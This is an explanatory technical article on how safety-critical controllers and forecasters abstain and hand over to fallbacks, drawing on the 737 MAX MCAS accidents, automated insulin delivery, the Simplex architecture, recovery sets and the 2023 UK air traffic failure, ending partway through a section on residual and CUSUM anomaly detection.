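# Abstaining on anomalous inputs: uncertainty-aware prediction and fallback in safety-critical control and monitoring

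## What it means for a controller to abstain

In machine learning and control engineering, a system abstains when it withholds a model's prediction or action for the current input and relies on a fallback instead. The fallback may be a simpler controller, a stop, a preset value or a person. A monitor scores each input or prediction and determines whether the model's output is used. Engineers add monitors and fallbacks to systems that fly aircraft, dose drugs or watch patients because the measurements these systems use can be wrong or unlike anything in the model's training data.

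The Boeing 737 MAX, as first delivered, had a controller with no such check. This was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), part of the flight control software, which pushes the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. MCAS was a fixed rule written by engineers, but it depended on its input exactly as a learned controller does. According to the US aviation regulator (FAA, 2020), the MAX's engines are larger than its predecessor's and mounted higher and farther forward, and near a stall they make the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. MCAS restores the heavier feel. It acts in manual flight with the flaps up, when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air) passes a threshold. The aircraft has two vanes that measure this angle, one on each side of the nose, but the original MCAS read only one of them on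 any given flight.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with a left angle-of-attack vane that read about 21° too high. The vane had been miscalibrated during an earlier repair and nobody caught the error, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) from KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation board. After the crew retracted the flaps, the flight-control software MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots countered with the trim switches on the control wheel, which also reset MCAS, and five seconds later it pushed again because the reading was still false. It did so more than 20 times in the last six minutes, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) from the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency. One command could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5°, and two uncorrected commands were enough to reach the nose-down limit. All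 189 people on board died.

Less than five months later, on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the left vane's value jumped to 74.5° shortly after takeoff while the right one never exceeded 15.3°. All 157 people on board died. These figures come from the Ethiopian investigation, as summarised by the French investigation bureau, the BEA, in *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*. The BEA agrees with the Ethiopian findings on MCAS but argues that inadequate crew actions, some of them before MCAS first activated, also contributed. For Lion Air, the KNKT listed nine contributing factors, including maintenance, training and wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond. Although neither accident had a single cause, on both flights the control law did not use a second vane on the same aircraft whose reading contradicted the first.

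Boeing's redesigned software reads both angle-of-attack sensors. If the two angles differ by more than 5.5° for a set time, MCAS shuts off for the rest of the flight and a warning light comes on. In this simple form of abstention, the comparison is the monitor, and the fallback is for the pilots to fly by hand without MCAS. The FAA explained that the threshold had to be large enough to allow for sensor tolerances and ordinary differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage, but small enough to stop MCAS from acting on a false angle.

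### Control loops, forecasts and alarms

In a control loop, a sensor repeatedly measures something, an algorithm computes a command, and a device carries it out. A thermostat does this with room temperature and a heater. Each command changes the sensor's next reading, which is why engineers call this a loop. The sensor's readings, in order of arrival, form a time series, and a forecast estimates its future values. Many controllers forecast before they act because their commands take time to have an effect.

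A monitoring alarm alerts a person without changing the process it monitors. A bedside alarm, for example, sounds when a patient's oxygen level drops below a limit. The monitor in an abstaining system is similar, but it checks the model instead of the patient. Its miss rate is the share of model failures for which it raises no alarm in time, and its false alarm rate is the share of cases in which it raises an alarm although the model was reliable.

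Automated insulin delivery combines all of these parts. People with type 1 diabetes have to take insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little damages blood vessels over the years, while too much causes hypoglycemia, or dangerously low glucose. *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (Templer, 2022) traces the development of devices that automate part of the dosing. The simplest wearable ones, on sale since 2009, pause the pump when a sensor under the skin measures glucose below a threshold. A later type forecasts glucose, for example over the next 30 minutes, and pauses the pump before glucose falls too low. Hybrid systems also raise and lower the background dose rate, but the wearer still has to enter meals.

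Even rapid-acting insulin takes 10 to 15 minutes to start working, peaks at 40 to 60 minutes and can last four to six hours. Stopping the pump does not remove the insulin it delivered an hour earlier.

The calculations that follow use an imaginary pump of this kind, with illustrative numbers. A learned model reads the glucose sensor, forecasts glucose over the next half hour and sets a dose rate every five minutes, or 288 times a day.

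### Selective prediction

The usual mathematical description of a model that may abstain is a pair (*f*, *g*). The predictor *f* turns an input *x* into a prediction. The selection rule *g* looks at the same input and returns 1 to accept the prediction or 0 to reject it. Two numbers then describe the pair:

- coverage = accepted cases ÷ all cases
- selective risk = total loss on the accepted cases ÷ number of accepted cases

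The loss is any measure of error that suits the task. For the pump's forecasts, it can be the absolute difference, in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), between the forecast and the glucose level the sensor later measures. Here are ten illustrative forecasts, sorted by the uncertainty score that the selection rule uses.

| Case | Uncertainty score | Forecast error (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 |
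| 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 10 |
| 5 | 9 | 8 |
| 6 | 11 | 14 |
| 7 | 12 | 36 |
| 8 | 15 | 16 |
| 9 | 22 | 30 |
| 10 | 30 | 50 |

If the model answers every time, coverage is 100% and the average error is 180 ÷ 10 = 18 mg/dL. A rule that rejects scores above 20 removes cases 9 and 10, which lowers coverage to 80% and selective risk to 100 ÷ 8 = 12.5 mg/dL. A stricter rule that rejects scores above 11 leaves six cases, for a coverage of 60% and a selective risk of 48 ÷ 6 = 8 mg/dL, but it also rejects case 8, which was not a bad forecast. Case 7 has a large error but a low score, so the looser rule accepts it.

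Selective risk alone is therefore a poor target, because a rule can usually lower it by answering less often. A designer has to fix either selective risk or coverage and improve the other. Templer cites an analysis of 14,899 European users of one hybrid system, the MiniMed 670G, in which the automatic mode ran 81.4% of the time on average. This figure is only a rough counterpart to coverage, because people also leave the mode by choice.

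The reject option goes back to the engineer C. K. Chow, who in 1957 worked out the best decision rule for a character-reading machine that can reject a character instead of identifying it. In 1970 he showed how such a machine's error rate falls as its rejection rate rises, with a single threshold setting both rates.

Chow's machine gave one answer per input, but a forecaster gives one for each future time step, and only some of them may be reliable. In *Bounded-Abstention Multi-horizon Time series Forecasting*, Stradiotti, Devos and colleagues (2026) let the selection rule return a start and an end instead of a yes or no. Their forecaster can abstain on the whole horizon, keep the forecast up to some step, or keep any unbroken stretch. Coverage is then measured in time steps, and the selection rule minimises selective risk while keeping average coverage above a chosen floor. These rules did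 better than existing baselines in tests on 24 datasets. For the pump, keeping the early part is the natural choice, since a forecast may be good for ten minutes and close to worthless at thirty. But the controller's insulin peaks after 40 to 60 minutes, so ten good minutes may not help it, and the forecaster's loss function does not measure whether they do.

### Random outcomes, unfamiliar inputs and false readings

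A prediction can be unreliable for three quite different reasons, and a single uncertainty score tends to blur them.

Sometimes the outcome is random given what the sensor measures, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. Someone wearing an insulin pump may or may not eat in the next 20 minutes, so two identical glucose histories can lead to very different values half an hour later. More training data of the same sort would not remove this uncertainty, but an additional measurement might, and so might having the wearer announce meals.

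An input is out-of-distribution if it is of a kind that the training data did not cover. The model's uncertainty about such an input is epistemic, which means that more data could reduce it. Suppose the pump's model was trained on adults with regular daily routines, and a pregnant woman or a night-shift worker now wears the pump. Templer lists both among the groups whose physiology or habits affect glucose control differently. The readings are accurate and the outcome may be quite predictable, but this model has not learned to predict it for these wearers.

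A sensor can also be wrong, as the Lion Air vane was. At one point it recorded 18° while the other vane recorded −3°. An aircraft close to a stall can reach 18°, so no one could have detected the fault from that reading alone. The Ethiopian reading of 74.5° was clearly absurd, and a simple plausibility limit would have caught it. The FAA calls both readings "valid erroneous" data. The electronics check the sensor's circuit, find no fault and pass the value on labelled "valid", although a bent vane or a bad calibration has made it false.

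The distinction matters because each problem needs a different remedy. A designer can handle randomness by widening the forecast's error bars or acting more cautiously, and unfamiliarity by collecting more data or comparing each input with the training set. A false but ordinary-looking reading calls for a second source of information, such as another sensor or a physical model of what the reading should be. Stradiotti and colleagues use a single score, training a neural network to predict the variance of its own errors. This is a sensible measure of randomness in series that resemble the training data. For other series, the predicted variance is itself an extrapolation and may be small when it should be large. It may also be too small in case 7 in the table, if the cause was a loose sensor that produced a smooth and believable curve.

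### Calibration

A monitor that relies on stated uncertainty needs that uncertainty to be calibrated, meaning that it matches observed frequency. If a model gives 90% intervals, such as "between 95 and 140 mg/dL in half an hour", about 90% of the true values should fall inside them. The share that does is the interval coverage, which is different from the coverage defined above.

Calibration is a weak guarantee for a controller because it describes average performance and doesn't show whether errors cluster. With 288 forecasts a day, perfectly calibrated 90% intervals still miss about 29 times. For the same daily calibration figure, those misses might be scattered across the day and do little harm, or they might occur consecutively and fill nearly two and a half hours of a single night.

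Conformal calibration sets such an interval from the ranks of past errors, without assuming how they are distributed. Suppose a forecaster is tested on 99 cases that were not used in training, and the 90th smallest error is 24 mg/dL. The interval "forecast plus or minus 24" will then contain the next true value with a probability of at least 90%, provided that the new case and the 99 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the hundred is equally probable. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, and 90 of those ranks lie within the limit. Successive measurements in a time series are not generally exchangeable. If a day of glucose readings were shuffled, they could jump from 60 to 250 mg/dL within five minutes, which does not happen in a real patient. Forecast errors also come in runs, so a large error now makes another more likely five minutes later,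 and the wearer's condition drifts over weeks. Stradiotti and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming exchangeability only between whole series, such as those of different patients, and not between the time steps within a series. That assumption is reasonable for deciding which patients' forecasts to show to a doctor, but it gives no guarantee about the next five minutes for one particular patient.

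### Abstaining is also an action

A classifier that abstains returns no label. If a program that sorts scans declines to label one, the scan goes to a radiologist and does not change while it waits. Selective risk fits that situation because it assigns no loss to a rejected case.

A controller has no such option. When the pump's model abstains, the next command is still due, and the pump will deliver something: the previous rate, a preset rate, or no insulin. No insulin is also a dose, and for somebody whose glucose is high and rising it is the wrong one. So abstaining is itself an action, with a risk of its own, and the quantity to judge is the risk of the whole system:

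system risk = coverage × model's risk on accepted cases + (1 − coverage) × fallback's risk on rejected cases

The ten cases show how much the last term can matter. The right-hand column now represents the distance between the wearer's glucose and the target about two hours after a dose that the model chose. With the model always in charge, the average is 18. With the looser rule, the model handles eight cases at an average of 12.5, and the fallback takes over the two in which the model would have averaged 40. If the fallback averages 25 on those two, the system's risk is 0.8 × 12.5 + 0.2 × 25 = 15, so abstaining helps. If the fallback averages 70, the risk is 0.8 × 12.5 + 0.2 × 70 = 24, which is worse than never abstaining. Coverage and selective risk are the same in both versions, so examining only the model and its monitor would not show which system is better.

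A fallback should be judged by its performance on the cases the model rejects, which are likely to be hard for the fallback too. If the model abstains because the glucose sensor has failed, any fallback that reads the same sensor has no better data. Human operators can also struggle with these cases. Air France 447 crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected because of unreliable airspeed readings, leaving the pilots to fly manually.

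Unlike abstaining when sorting scans, abstaining in control also changes what happens next. If the pump stops for half an hour, glucose hardly responds at first, since insulin from earlier doses is still near its peak. The insulin shortage appears later, perhaps after the model has resumed control, and the model then has to correct a problem that the fallback caused. Ten pauses in a row may be harmful even if one is not, so the risk of abstaining depends on how much insulin is already in the body and how long the monitor will keep the model from controlling the pump.

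The redesigned 737 MAX also faced this problem. Its fallback is to fly without MCAS, but the aircraft then does not satisfy the rules on control feel. The FAA accepted this for the remainder of a flight. The lighter feel arises only in small areas of the flight envelope where the aircraft does not normally operate, and Boeing and the regulator had run extensive tests to confirm that its basic stall behaviour complies both with and without MCAS.

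They also chose not to have MCAS abstain when the electronics detect a broken circuit in one vane. MCAS can then no longer compare the two vanes, so it continues with the other one alone. If that vane failed independently on the same flight, MCAS would again have a false angle and nothing to check it against. The FAA considered this extremely improbable. The new software also limits the damage, because MCAS can now give only one nose-down command, of at most 2.5°, each time the measured angle rises past the threshold.

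## Choosing the fallback before building the detector

Engineers should choose the fallback before they build the monitor, because the fallback's limits determine what the monitor must meet: how early the model has to abstain, how often it may do so, and in which states abstaining is safe.

Suppose the insulin pump falls back on a preset dose rate and sounds an alarm so that the wearer checks their glucose with a finger-stick meter. If the wearer will tolerate four such alarms a day (an illustrative figure), the monitor can trigger at no more than 4 of the 288 daily time steps, or 1.4%. A detector with a false alarm rate of 5% per time step would trigger about 14 times a day, which would make it unusable with this fallback, however few failures it missed.

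The preset rate is a reasonable dose for someone whose glucose is steady, but switching to it cannot undo a large dose that the model gave ten minutes earlier on a false reading. The monitor has to detect that kind of reading before the pump delivers the dose, but it might safely take half an hour to detect a slow sensor drift at night.

### Kinds of fallback

The simplest fallback is to repeat the last command, which needs no measurement and works well for short gaps such as a lost radio message. This becomes more dangerous the longer the gap lasts and the faster conditions were changing when the model abstained. If the pump's model had just raised the dose rate to counter rising glucose, two more hours at that rate could cause hypoglycemia. If the last command was based on the anomalous input, repeating it prolongs the error.

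A preset output doesn't need a current measurement either, but someone must choose a suitable value for the machine or patient in advance. Bally, Thabit and colleagues (2017) describe an example in *Assessing the effectiveness of a 3-month day-and-night home closed-loop control*, their protocol for a home trial of automated insulin delivery, planned for 84 people. A smartphone algorithm calculates a new insulin rate every 10 minutes and sends it to the pump. If the sensor's glucose readings stop, the pump returns to the wearer's usual preprogrammed rates within 30 minutes. This time limit reduces the risk of giving too much or too little insulin.

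Preprogrammed delivery is dangerous when glucose is already low, because the pump keeps adding insulin. Earlier systems also returned to it whenever the phone lost contact with the pump. In this trial, the pump receives the sensor's signal directly, so it can still suspend insulin at a low reading when the phone is out of range. It cannot do so if the sensor fails, because it then has no reading to compare with its threshold. As a further safeguard, Bally and colleagues admitted only people who lived with someone trained to inject glucagon, a hormone that raises blood glucose.

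A simpler controller still needs feedback, though usually from fewer sensors than the learned model. It becomes dangerous outside the conditions it was designed for, or when it relies on the same broken sensor as the learned model. In 2018 Google and its sister company DeepMind described a learned controller that ran the cooling in several Google data centres and had a simpler controller as its fallback. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors and searched for the settings that would use the least energy. It discarded actions whose effects it could not predict confidently, and the local control system checked the rest against safety limits. Operators could leave the AI mode at any time, and the site's ordinary rule-based automation then took over. That automation was already standard in the industry, so the main drawback of abstaining was higher electricity use. In 2022 the two companies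 reported live trials of a reinforcement-learning controller at two commercial facilities, with energy savings of about 9% and 13%.

A safe stop needs only the measurements used to bring the machine to rest, such as a robot's own speed. It works if rest is harmless, which depends on the machine, where it stops and how long it stays stopped. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a car that brakes to a halt in the fast lane creates a new hazard. Stopping an insulin pump may be harmless for an hour but dangerous overnight.

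The remaining option is a person, who can use evidence that no sensor captures but needs time and trustworthy information to do so.

### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers paired untrusted controllers with simple ones long before the untrusted part was a neural network. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) wanted to replace control software while the plant kept running, and they demonstrated their method on a semiconductor manufacturing process. Simplex combines a high-performance controller that has no safety guarantee, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches between them. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies the same arrangement to deep learning and points out that engineers have to design a new switching rule for each system.

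Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose a programmer has a slow, verified sorting routine and a fast one that is too complex to verify. A small verified layer lets the fast routine rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, then checks in one pass that the result is in order. If the fast routine is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the items instead, so the output is correct whatever the fast routine does.

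Commands to a machine are harder to check than a sorted list, because there is often no test for whether a command is correct. Simplex instead checks the state that the command would lead to. If the verified controller could still recover from that state, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise, the monitor rejects the command and the verified controller takes over.

In an illustrative example, a cart moves towards a wall at 4 metres per second, and its verified brake can slow it by 2 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is *v*²/(2*a*) = 16 ÷ 4 = 4 metres. The learned controller's command would keep the cart at the same speed for another half second, bringing it 2 metres closer to the wall. If the wall is 7 metres away, 5 metres will remain, so the monitor allows the command. If the wall is 5.5 metres away, only 3.5 metres would remain and the cart could no longer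 stop in time, so the monitor has to brake now, while the cart can still stop with 1.5 metres to spare.

If the brake is twice as strong, the stopping distance falls to 2 metres and the monitor can allow the command in both cases. A better fallback therefore increases coverage without changing the model.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one that uses control laws from the older 747. Engineers had more than 25 years of experience with those laws. To benefit from them, the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller can fly it stably. Sha adds that, besides verifying the simple controller's own behaviour, engineers must verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt it and that it always runs on time.

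For the cart, one formula gives the region from which the brake can recover, but most systems have no such formula. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) groups the existing methods into three families. Methods in the first derive an algebraic switching condition in advance, so the monitor has little to calculate during operation. Those in the second approximate the region once and store it. Those in the third prove during operation that recovery is possible, and one version uses a stored safe sequence of commands if the proof takes too long. Every method has to err towards a region that is too small. The monitor then switches more often than necessary, but an overestimate would let the model steer into states from which the fallback cannot recover.

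Runtime assurance is the broader term for checking and limiting an untrusted function while it operates. ASTM International's standard practice F3269 extends the Simplex pattern to aircraft systems in general. The untrusted part can be any complex function, such as a route planner, and a design can include several recovery functions instead of a single backup controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the extra layer is meant to let a learned controller act only while the assumptions behind its safe use still hold, and that it does not make the controller verifiable.

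One of those assumptions is that the monitor has accurate information about the system's state. A Simplex monitor given a false distance to the wall would let the cart crash, just as MCAS responded wrongly to a false angle of attack. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) partly addresses this by switching controllers when a separate uncertainty monitor triggers, as well as when the state approaches the edge of the safe region. The fallback then has to work when some of the state information may be wrong.

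### The recovery set

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, define exactly what a fallback must achieve after it loses part of its information. Their definition has these parts:

- *x* is the true state of the system, and *X* is the set of states that satisfy the safety constraints.
- *g*(*x*) is the measurement that remains trustworthy after the learned component fails.
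- π is the recovery policy, which turns that measurement into a command.
- *w* is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, from a known and bounded set *W*.
- *f*(*x*, *u*, *w*) is the next state after command *u* and disturbance *w*.

A subset *R* of *X* is a recovery set under the policy π if

*f*(*x*, π(*g*(*x*)), *w*) is in *R*, for every *x* in *R* and every *w* in *W*.

In words, if the system starts anywhere in *R* and follows the recovery policy, it will still be in *R* one step later, whatever the disturbance. The same applies at every later step, so the system stays safe indefinitely. The policy takes only *g*(*x*) as input, not the full state.

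Sinha and colleagues apply this to a delivery drone that uses a neural network to detect obstacles in its camera images. When the network becomes unreliable, the drone can land. Once it is landed and motionless, the recovery policy is to leave the motors off, which requires no camera. If the drone is in a field and no gust in *W* is strong enough to move it, its state does not change. The condition therefore holds, and the landed states in the field form a recovery set.

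A drone on a road with its motors off will also stay where it is, but a car may hit it. The safety constraints exclude that state from *X*, so *R* cannot contain it. A drone hovering above the field is not in this recovery set either, because it would fall if the motors stopped. It needs a separate descent plan that must end inside *R*.

The descent limits where the drone may fly. Suppose, for illustration, that the field is a square with sides of 100 metres, the drone descends at 3 metres per second, and without its camera it can drift sideways at up to 1 metre per second. A descent from 60 metres takes 20 seconds, so the drone can drift up to 20 metres. It must therefore start at least 20 metres inside every edge, which leaves a square of 60 by 60 metres, or 36% of the field. From 30 metres up, it can drift at most 10 metres, and the usable share rises to 64%. If the drone is flying at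 10 metres per second and the monitor takes two seconds to detect a failure, the drone needs another 20 metres of field ahead of it. The fallback and the size of the field therefore determine how long the detector may take.

Designers often build the detector without first choosing a fallback. Sinha and colleagues note that earlier work typically assumed a safe fallback was always available, or that errors in the system's estimates would stay within known bounds. Their controller adjusts the flight to keep a path into a recovery set open throughout.

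The insulin pump may have no recovery set. After the sensor fails, the only trustworthy measurements are the pump's own records of time and delivered insulin, while the disturbances include meals and exercise. No preset rate can keep glucose within safe limits indefinitely regardless of what the wearer eats. The designer can make a weaker claim, for example that someone who starts at a steady 120 mg/dL will stay safe for three hours without food or exercise (illustrative figures). Preset delivery then only gives the wearer time to respond, so the fallback must also include an alarm that works without the sensor.

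### Several fallbacks in order

A system can also have several fallbacks and try them in a fixed order. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, propose such a ladder for robots. At each step, the robot generates several candidate actions, and a learned model ranks them by their predicted progress and risk. A fixed safety check, with no learned parts, removes every candidate that breaks a limit. If none remains, the robot goes through four responses until one succeeds:

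1. **Stop:** perform a braking manoeuvre that engineers have certified for this robot.
2. **Recover:** reverse to the most recent state in which at least one action passed the check.
3. **Replan:** generate more candidates over a shorter time horizon.
4. **Escalate:** ask a person to take control remotely.

The ladder depends on the safety check passing an action only if the robot could still perform the certified stop afterwards. Without this condition, a robot could avoid a collision at every step and still end up going too fast to stop.

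Zhong and colleagues tested the design in simulation, with 600 episodes for each configuration. The first three measures in the table are shares of episodes.

| Configuration | Task success | Collision | Stuck | Fallback rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 54% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| With a one-step collision check | 53% | 11% | 14% | 6% |
| With the full safety check | 55% | 4% | 17% | 11% |
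| With the full check and learned ranking | 62% | 3% | 9% | 8% |

The full safety check greatly reduced collisions, but the robot got stuck more often. The learned ranking mostly fixed this by choosing more useful actions from those that passed. Because the robot takes only actions that pass the check, a bad ranking can make it less useful but cannot make it break a limit.

The guarantee covers only the hazards in the robot's model. Zhong and colleagues mention transparent obstacles that the depth sensor misses, loads that lengthen the stopping distance, and people who walk into the robot's path after the check. The problem that triggered the fallback may also affect the lower rungs of the ladder. If the cameras have produced a false map, replanning with the same cameras will probably produce another bad plan, so the extra rung adds little protection.

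### The UK air traffic failure of 28 August 2023

In an air traffic failure in the UK, the backup had the same fault as the system it was supposed to replace. The software had no learned components.

NATS, the company that manages most UK air traffic, uses a system called FPRSA-R to process flight plans. The system receives them from the European agency Eurocontrol, extracts the part of each route in UK airspace and passes it on for display to air traffic controllers. According to the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), commissioned by the CAA, the UK aviation regulator, the system received at 08:32 a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly. The plan complied fully with international rules. Eurocontrol had added extra waypoints to it, as it normally does.

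FPRSA-R found the point where the flight would enter UK airspace and then searched for the exit. It discarded two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan. The next was Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. That code was in the original plan, but it stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software accepted DVL as the exit, which produced a route that left UK airspace long before entering it. This was impossible, so the primary system disconnected itself to keep false data from reaching controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and also shut down. Both systems had stopped within about 20 seconds.

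Two slower fallbacks remained. Controllers could keep using the four hours of processed flight data held in the wider air traffic system. As is usual when holding the last value, the data became less accurate as aircraft changed their routes, speeds and departure times. Staff could also enter flight plans by hand, but only about 60 an hour, compared with the 700 to 800 that the automatic system handled in a typical busy hour. NATS therefore had to limit traffic. The sequence below comes from the review and from NATS's own published investigation.

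| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both systems stop, and staff begin entering data by hand |
| 08:59 | Engineers try to restart the software |
| 11:00 | A limit of 360 flights an hour takes effect |
| 11:47 | An on-call specialist arrives on site |
| 12:30 | The limit falls to 60 flights an hour |
| 12:32 | The stored flight data run out |
| 12:39 | NATS contacts the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft |
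| 12:58 | The manufacturer tells operators how to isolate the plan |
| 13:00 | The limit falls to 30 flights an hour |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 18:03 | The last restrictions end |

Restarting FPRSA-R did not help because the flight plan stayed at the front of a queue in another system. That system resent the plan whenever the two reconnected, and the faulty route calculation began again. The error log did not identify the plan. Once the manufacturer's engineers explained how to move the plan to a separate queue, NATS could fix the problem quickly.

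NATS recorded no safety incidents directly caused by the failure, so the fallbacks protected aircraft in flight. But the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers. The CAA estimated that about 300,000 had their flights cancelled, 95,000 waited more than three hours and at least another 300,000 had shorter delays. The review put the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million.

Manual entry would have been an adequate fallback for a system that could reject individual plans. Staff could have entered up to 60 of the 800 plans an hour by hand, or 7.5%, and only one plan that morning needed it. Because FPRSA-R shut down completely, all 800 an hour had to be entered manually. NATS estimated that replacing 80% of the automatic capacity would take about 200 more staff and cost £10.75 million a year, and it expected more data-entry errors. The review agreed that the extra staffing was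 not justified.

NATS defended the shutdown by saying that the software could not tell whether one plan or many were affected. In a statement a week after the failure, NATS (2023) said the system could not reject the plan without knowing the possible consequences, or pass it on without the risk of misleading controllers. The review panel disagreed and argued that the design should have isolated the plan. Tests in June 2024 strengthened the panel's case, as NATS found that the original 2018 software had contained a check that would have sent this plan to staff and continued with the others. The manufacturer left the check out when it rewrote the software in 2021. NATS had not known that the check existed.

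FPRSA-R had processed more than 15 million plans before that day. If two systems each failed independently on one plan in 15 million, both would fail on the same plan only once in 225 trillion. The primary and backup had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, which made some hardware failures independent. But they ran the same software, so a plan that stopped one for this reason was certain to stop the other. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) also warns that copies of a learned component remain vulnerable to shared design faults, and says that using different algorithms or types of sensor reduces that risk. Two copies of one neural network will normally make the same error on the same input. Even networks with different designs may share many errors if they are trained on the same data.

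NATS told the panel that it uses different software in its most critical systems, such as radar and radio, but that development and safety checks make this expensive. Neither NATS nor the manufacturer knew of any other air traffic provider that did so for flight plans. The review asked NATS to re-examine its policy and explain which systems use different software, but did not require a different backup for FPRSA-R. The CAA closed that item in its *Recommendations from the Independent Review of NERL’s August 2023 Flight Planning System* (2025). The separate item on contingency arrangements remained open until the CAA's *Addendum* (2026) recorded it as complete.

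A simpler safeguard would have been to keep the backup from processing the plan that had just shut down the primary. Frequentis Comsoft agreed in hindsight that the design should have done this. The backup could then have continued with the other flights while staff examined the rejected plan.

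## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

Engineers can build the monitor once they know what the fallback requires. An input-side monitor examines only the measurements, not the model's prediction. It converts each measurement, or a stretch of recent ones, into an anomaly score and triggers the fallback when the score passes a threshold. Simple checks catch faults that engineers can describe in advance. Learned detectors can also catch unusual combinations of measurements that nobody listed, but their misses are much harder to predict.

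### Limits and second sensors

A range check triggers if a reading lies below a lower limit or above an upper one. A rate check compares two consecutive readings and triggers if |*y*(*t*) − *y*(*t* − 1)| exceeds a limit. For the pump, illustrative limits are 40 and 400 mg/dL, with a change of at most 25 mg/dL in five minutes. The output is a yes or no with an obvious reason, which helps whoever has to repair the system. These checks would have caught the false vane reading on the Ethiopian Airlines flight, but not the one on the Lion Air flight. A reading outside the limits may still be true. Glucose of 38 mg/dL is possible, so the pump should warn the wearer about such a reading and not just discard it.

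With two sensors, the system can compare readings and use |*y*₁ − *y*₂| as the score, as in the redesigned 737 MAX software. If the sensors disagree, the system can't tell from the comparison which is wrong, so it has to stop using both. With three, it can take the median and measure each sensor's distance from it. If three glucose sensors read 118, 121 and 64, the median is 118, the distances are 0, 3 and 54, and the system discards the 64. This works as long as only one sensor fails. Three sensors from the same faulty batch may give the same wrong value. Timing can also defeat a comparison, as it did on Qantas flight 72 in 2008, when brief spikes in one unit's data got past the aircraft's checks.

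The two instruments may also measure slightly different things. A wearable glucose sensor measures glucose in the fluid around cells, while a finger-stick meter measures it in blood. According to WTOP's *What you should know about wearable glucose monitors in wake of recall* (2026), the sensor can lag the meter by as much as 15 minutes. If glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL per minute, a sensor that is 15 minutes behind will read 30 mg/dL too high even when it is working properly. A fixed limit on the difference would either trigger during every rapid fall or be too loose the rest of the time.

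### Comparing a reading with a forecast

A physical model can stand in for the second sensor. The usual tool is the Kalman filter, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of a system's state and of how uncertain that estimate is. At each step it predicts the next reading, then uses the actual reading to correct the estimate. The difference *r* between the reading and the prediction is the residual. The filter also calculates *S*, the variance that the residual should have, and the test score is

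*q* = *r*² ÷ *S*

If the model is right and the errors follow a normal distribution, *q* has a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, so it exceeds 6.63 in 1% of cases and 10.83 in 0.1%. For several sensors, *r* becomes a vector, *S* becomes a matrix, and the score becomes *r*ᵀ*S*⁻¹*r*, which has a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per sensor.

Suppose the pump's filter estimates glucose at 140 mg/dL, with a variance of 23 (all numbers are illustrative). Recent insulin should lower glucose by 5 mg/dL in the next five minutes, so the filter predicts 135. Snacks, exercise and other effects the model leaves out add 13 to the variance, and sensor noise adds 64. The residual's variance is therefore *S* = 23 + 13 + 64 = 100, so a typical residual is about 10 mg/dL.

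| Reading | Residual | Score *q* | 1% threshold (6.63) | 0.1% threshold (10.83) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | −17 | 2.89 | accept | accept |
| 106 | −29 | 8.41 | reject | accept |
| 100 | −35 | 12.25 | reject | reject |

With 288 readings a day, the 1% threshold gives about three false alarms a day and the 0.1% threshold gives one every three or four days. Both are within the four a day that the wearer would tolerate. In practice there would be more false alarms, because a large score means only that the reading differs from the model's prediction, and an unannounced meal produces several large residuals in a row even when the sensor is working.

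The harm a false alarm causes depends on the fallback. In November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a recall of certain Tandem Mobi insulin pumps. Newsroom America reported in *FDA: Tandem Diabetes Recalls Tandem Mobi Insulin Pumps* (2026) that the pumps could falsely detect a blockage in the insulin flow, then suspend insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm. The manufacturer had counted 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by 28 October.

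The residual test also misses slow drift, in this case because the filter's estimate drifts with the sensor. Each time the filter accepts a reading, it moves its estimate part of the way towards that reading. In the example it moves by 36% of the residual, because 36 of the 100 units of variance come from the prediction and the rest from the sensor. If the sensor drifts downwards by 1 mg/dL every five minutes, the residual settles at −2.8 mg/dL, where each correction (36% of 2.8) matches the drift. The score is then 2.8² ÷ 100, or 0.08. After five hours the sensor reads 60 mg/dL too low and the filter's estimate is almost as far off, but the score is still too low for the test to flag the readings.

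A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small residuals that keep the same sign. For a downward drift the rule is

*C*(*t*) = the larger of 0 and *C*(*t* − 1) − *r*(*t*) − *k*

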